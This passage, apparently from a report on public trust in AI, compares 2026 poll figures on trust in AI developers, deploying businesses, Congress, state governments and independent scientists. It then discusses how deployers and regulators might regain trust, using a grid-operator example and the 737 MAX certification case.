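Surveys usually ask about "AI", although people may have different opinions of the firms that build it, the organisations that use it and the authorities that supervise it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) is one of the few to ask about organisations that use AI, and Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) compared several public bodies.

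| Who | What Americans said in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 24% have a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| Deployers | 27% trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 | Gallup |
| Congress | 36% trust it to make decisions about AI | Washington AI Network, June |
| State governments | 41% trust them to make decisions about AI | Washington AI Network, June |
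| Independent scientists | 54% trust them to make decisions about AI | Washington AI Network, June |

The questions differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little. The large gap between independent scientists and everyone else is more reliable, because Navigator Research found something similar in October. It asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts were chosen by 48%, a new federal agency by 33% and the AI companies by 21%, while 17% trusted none of the options.

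AI developers have different reputations. In a ranking of 100 well-known American brands that The Washington Times (2026) reported in May, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. People evidently distinguish between developers when nothing has gone wrong, but Longoni's experiments suggest they would distinguish less after a disaster. A careful developer might then have to prove that its models did not have the same fault.

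A deployer has an advantage in restoring trust because its customers can see some of what it does. A grid operator, for example, could switch off its agent for an afternoon, on a date announced in advance, and run the network by hand. This would show that it could cope without the agent, even to people who distrusted the developer. It would not show whether the agent was safe, and distrust of the developer could still reduce trust in the operator.

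Trust in regulators depends heavily on politics. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI. Yet eight in ten people in the same poll wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Distrust of the parties could extend to a new agency before it had made any decisions.

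Other experts may be slower than the public to trust a regulator again, and their opinion can matter more. Before the 737 MAX crashes, aviation authorities elsewhere largely accepted the American regulator's judgment that an American aircraft was safe. Afterwards, the European authority insisted on reviewing the redesigned aircraft itself and asked for further work. It cleared the plane in January 2021, two months after the American regulator did, and China waited until December 2021. If a regulator had waived a test that might have prevented a blackout, foreign regulators would have good reason to run that test themselves before allowing the same AI agent onto their grids.
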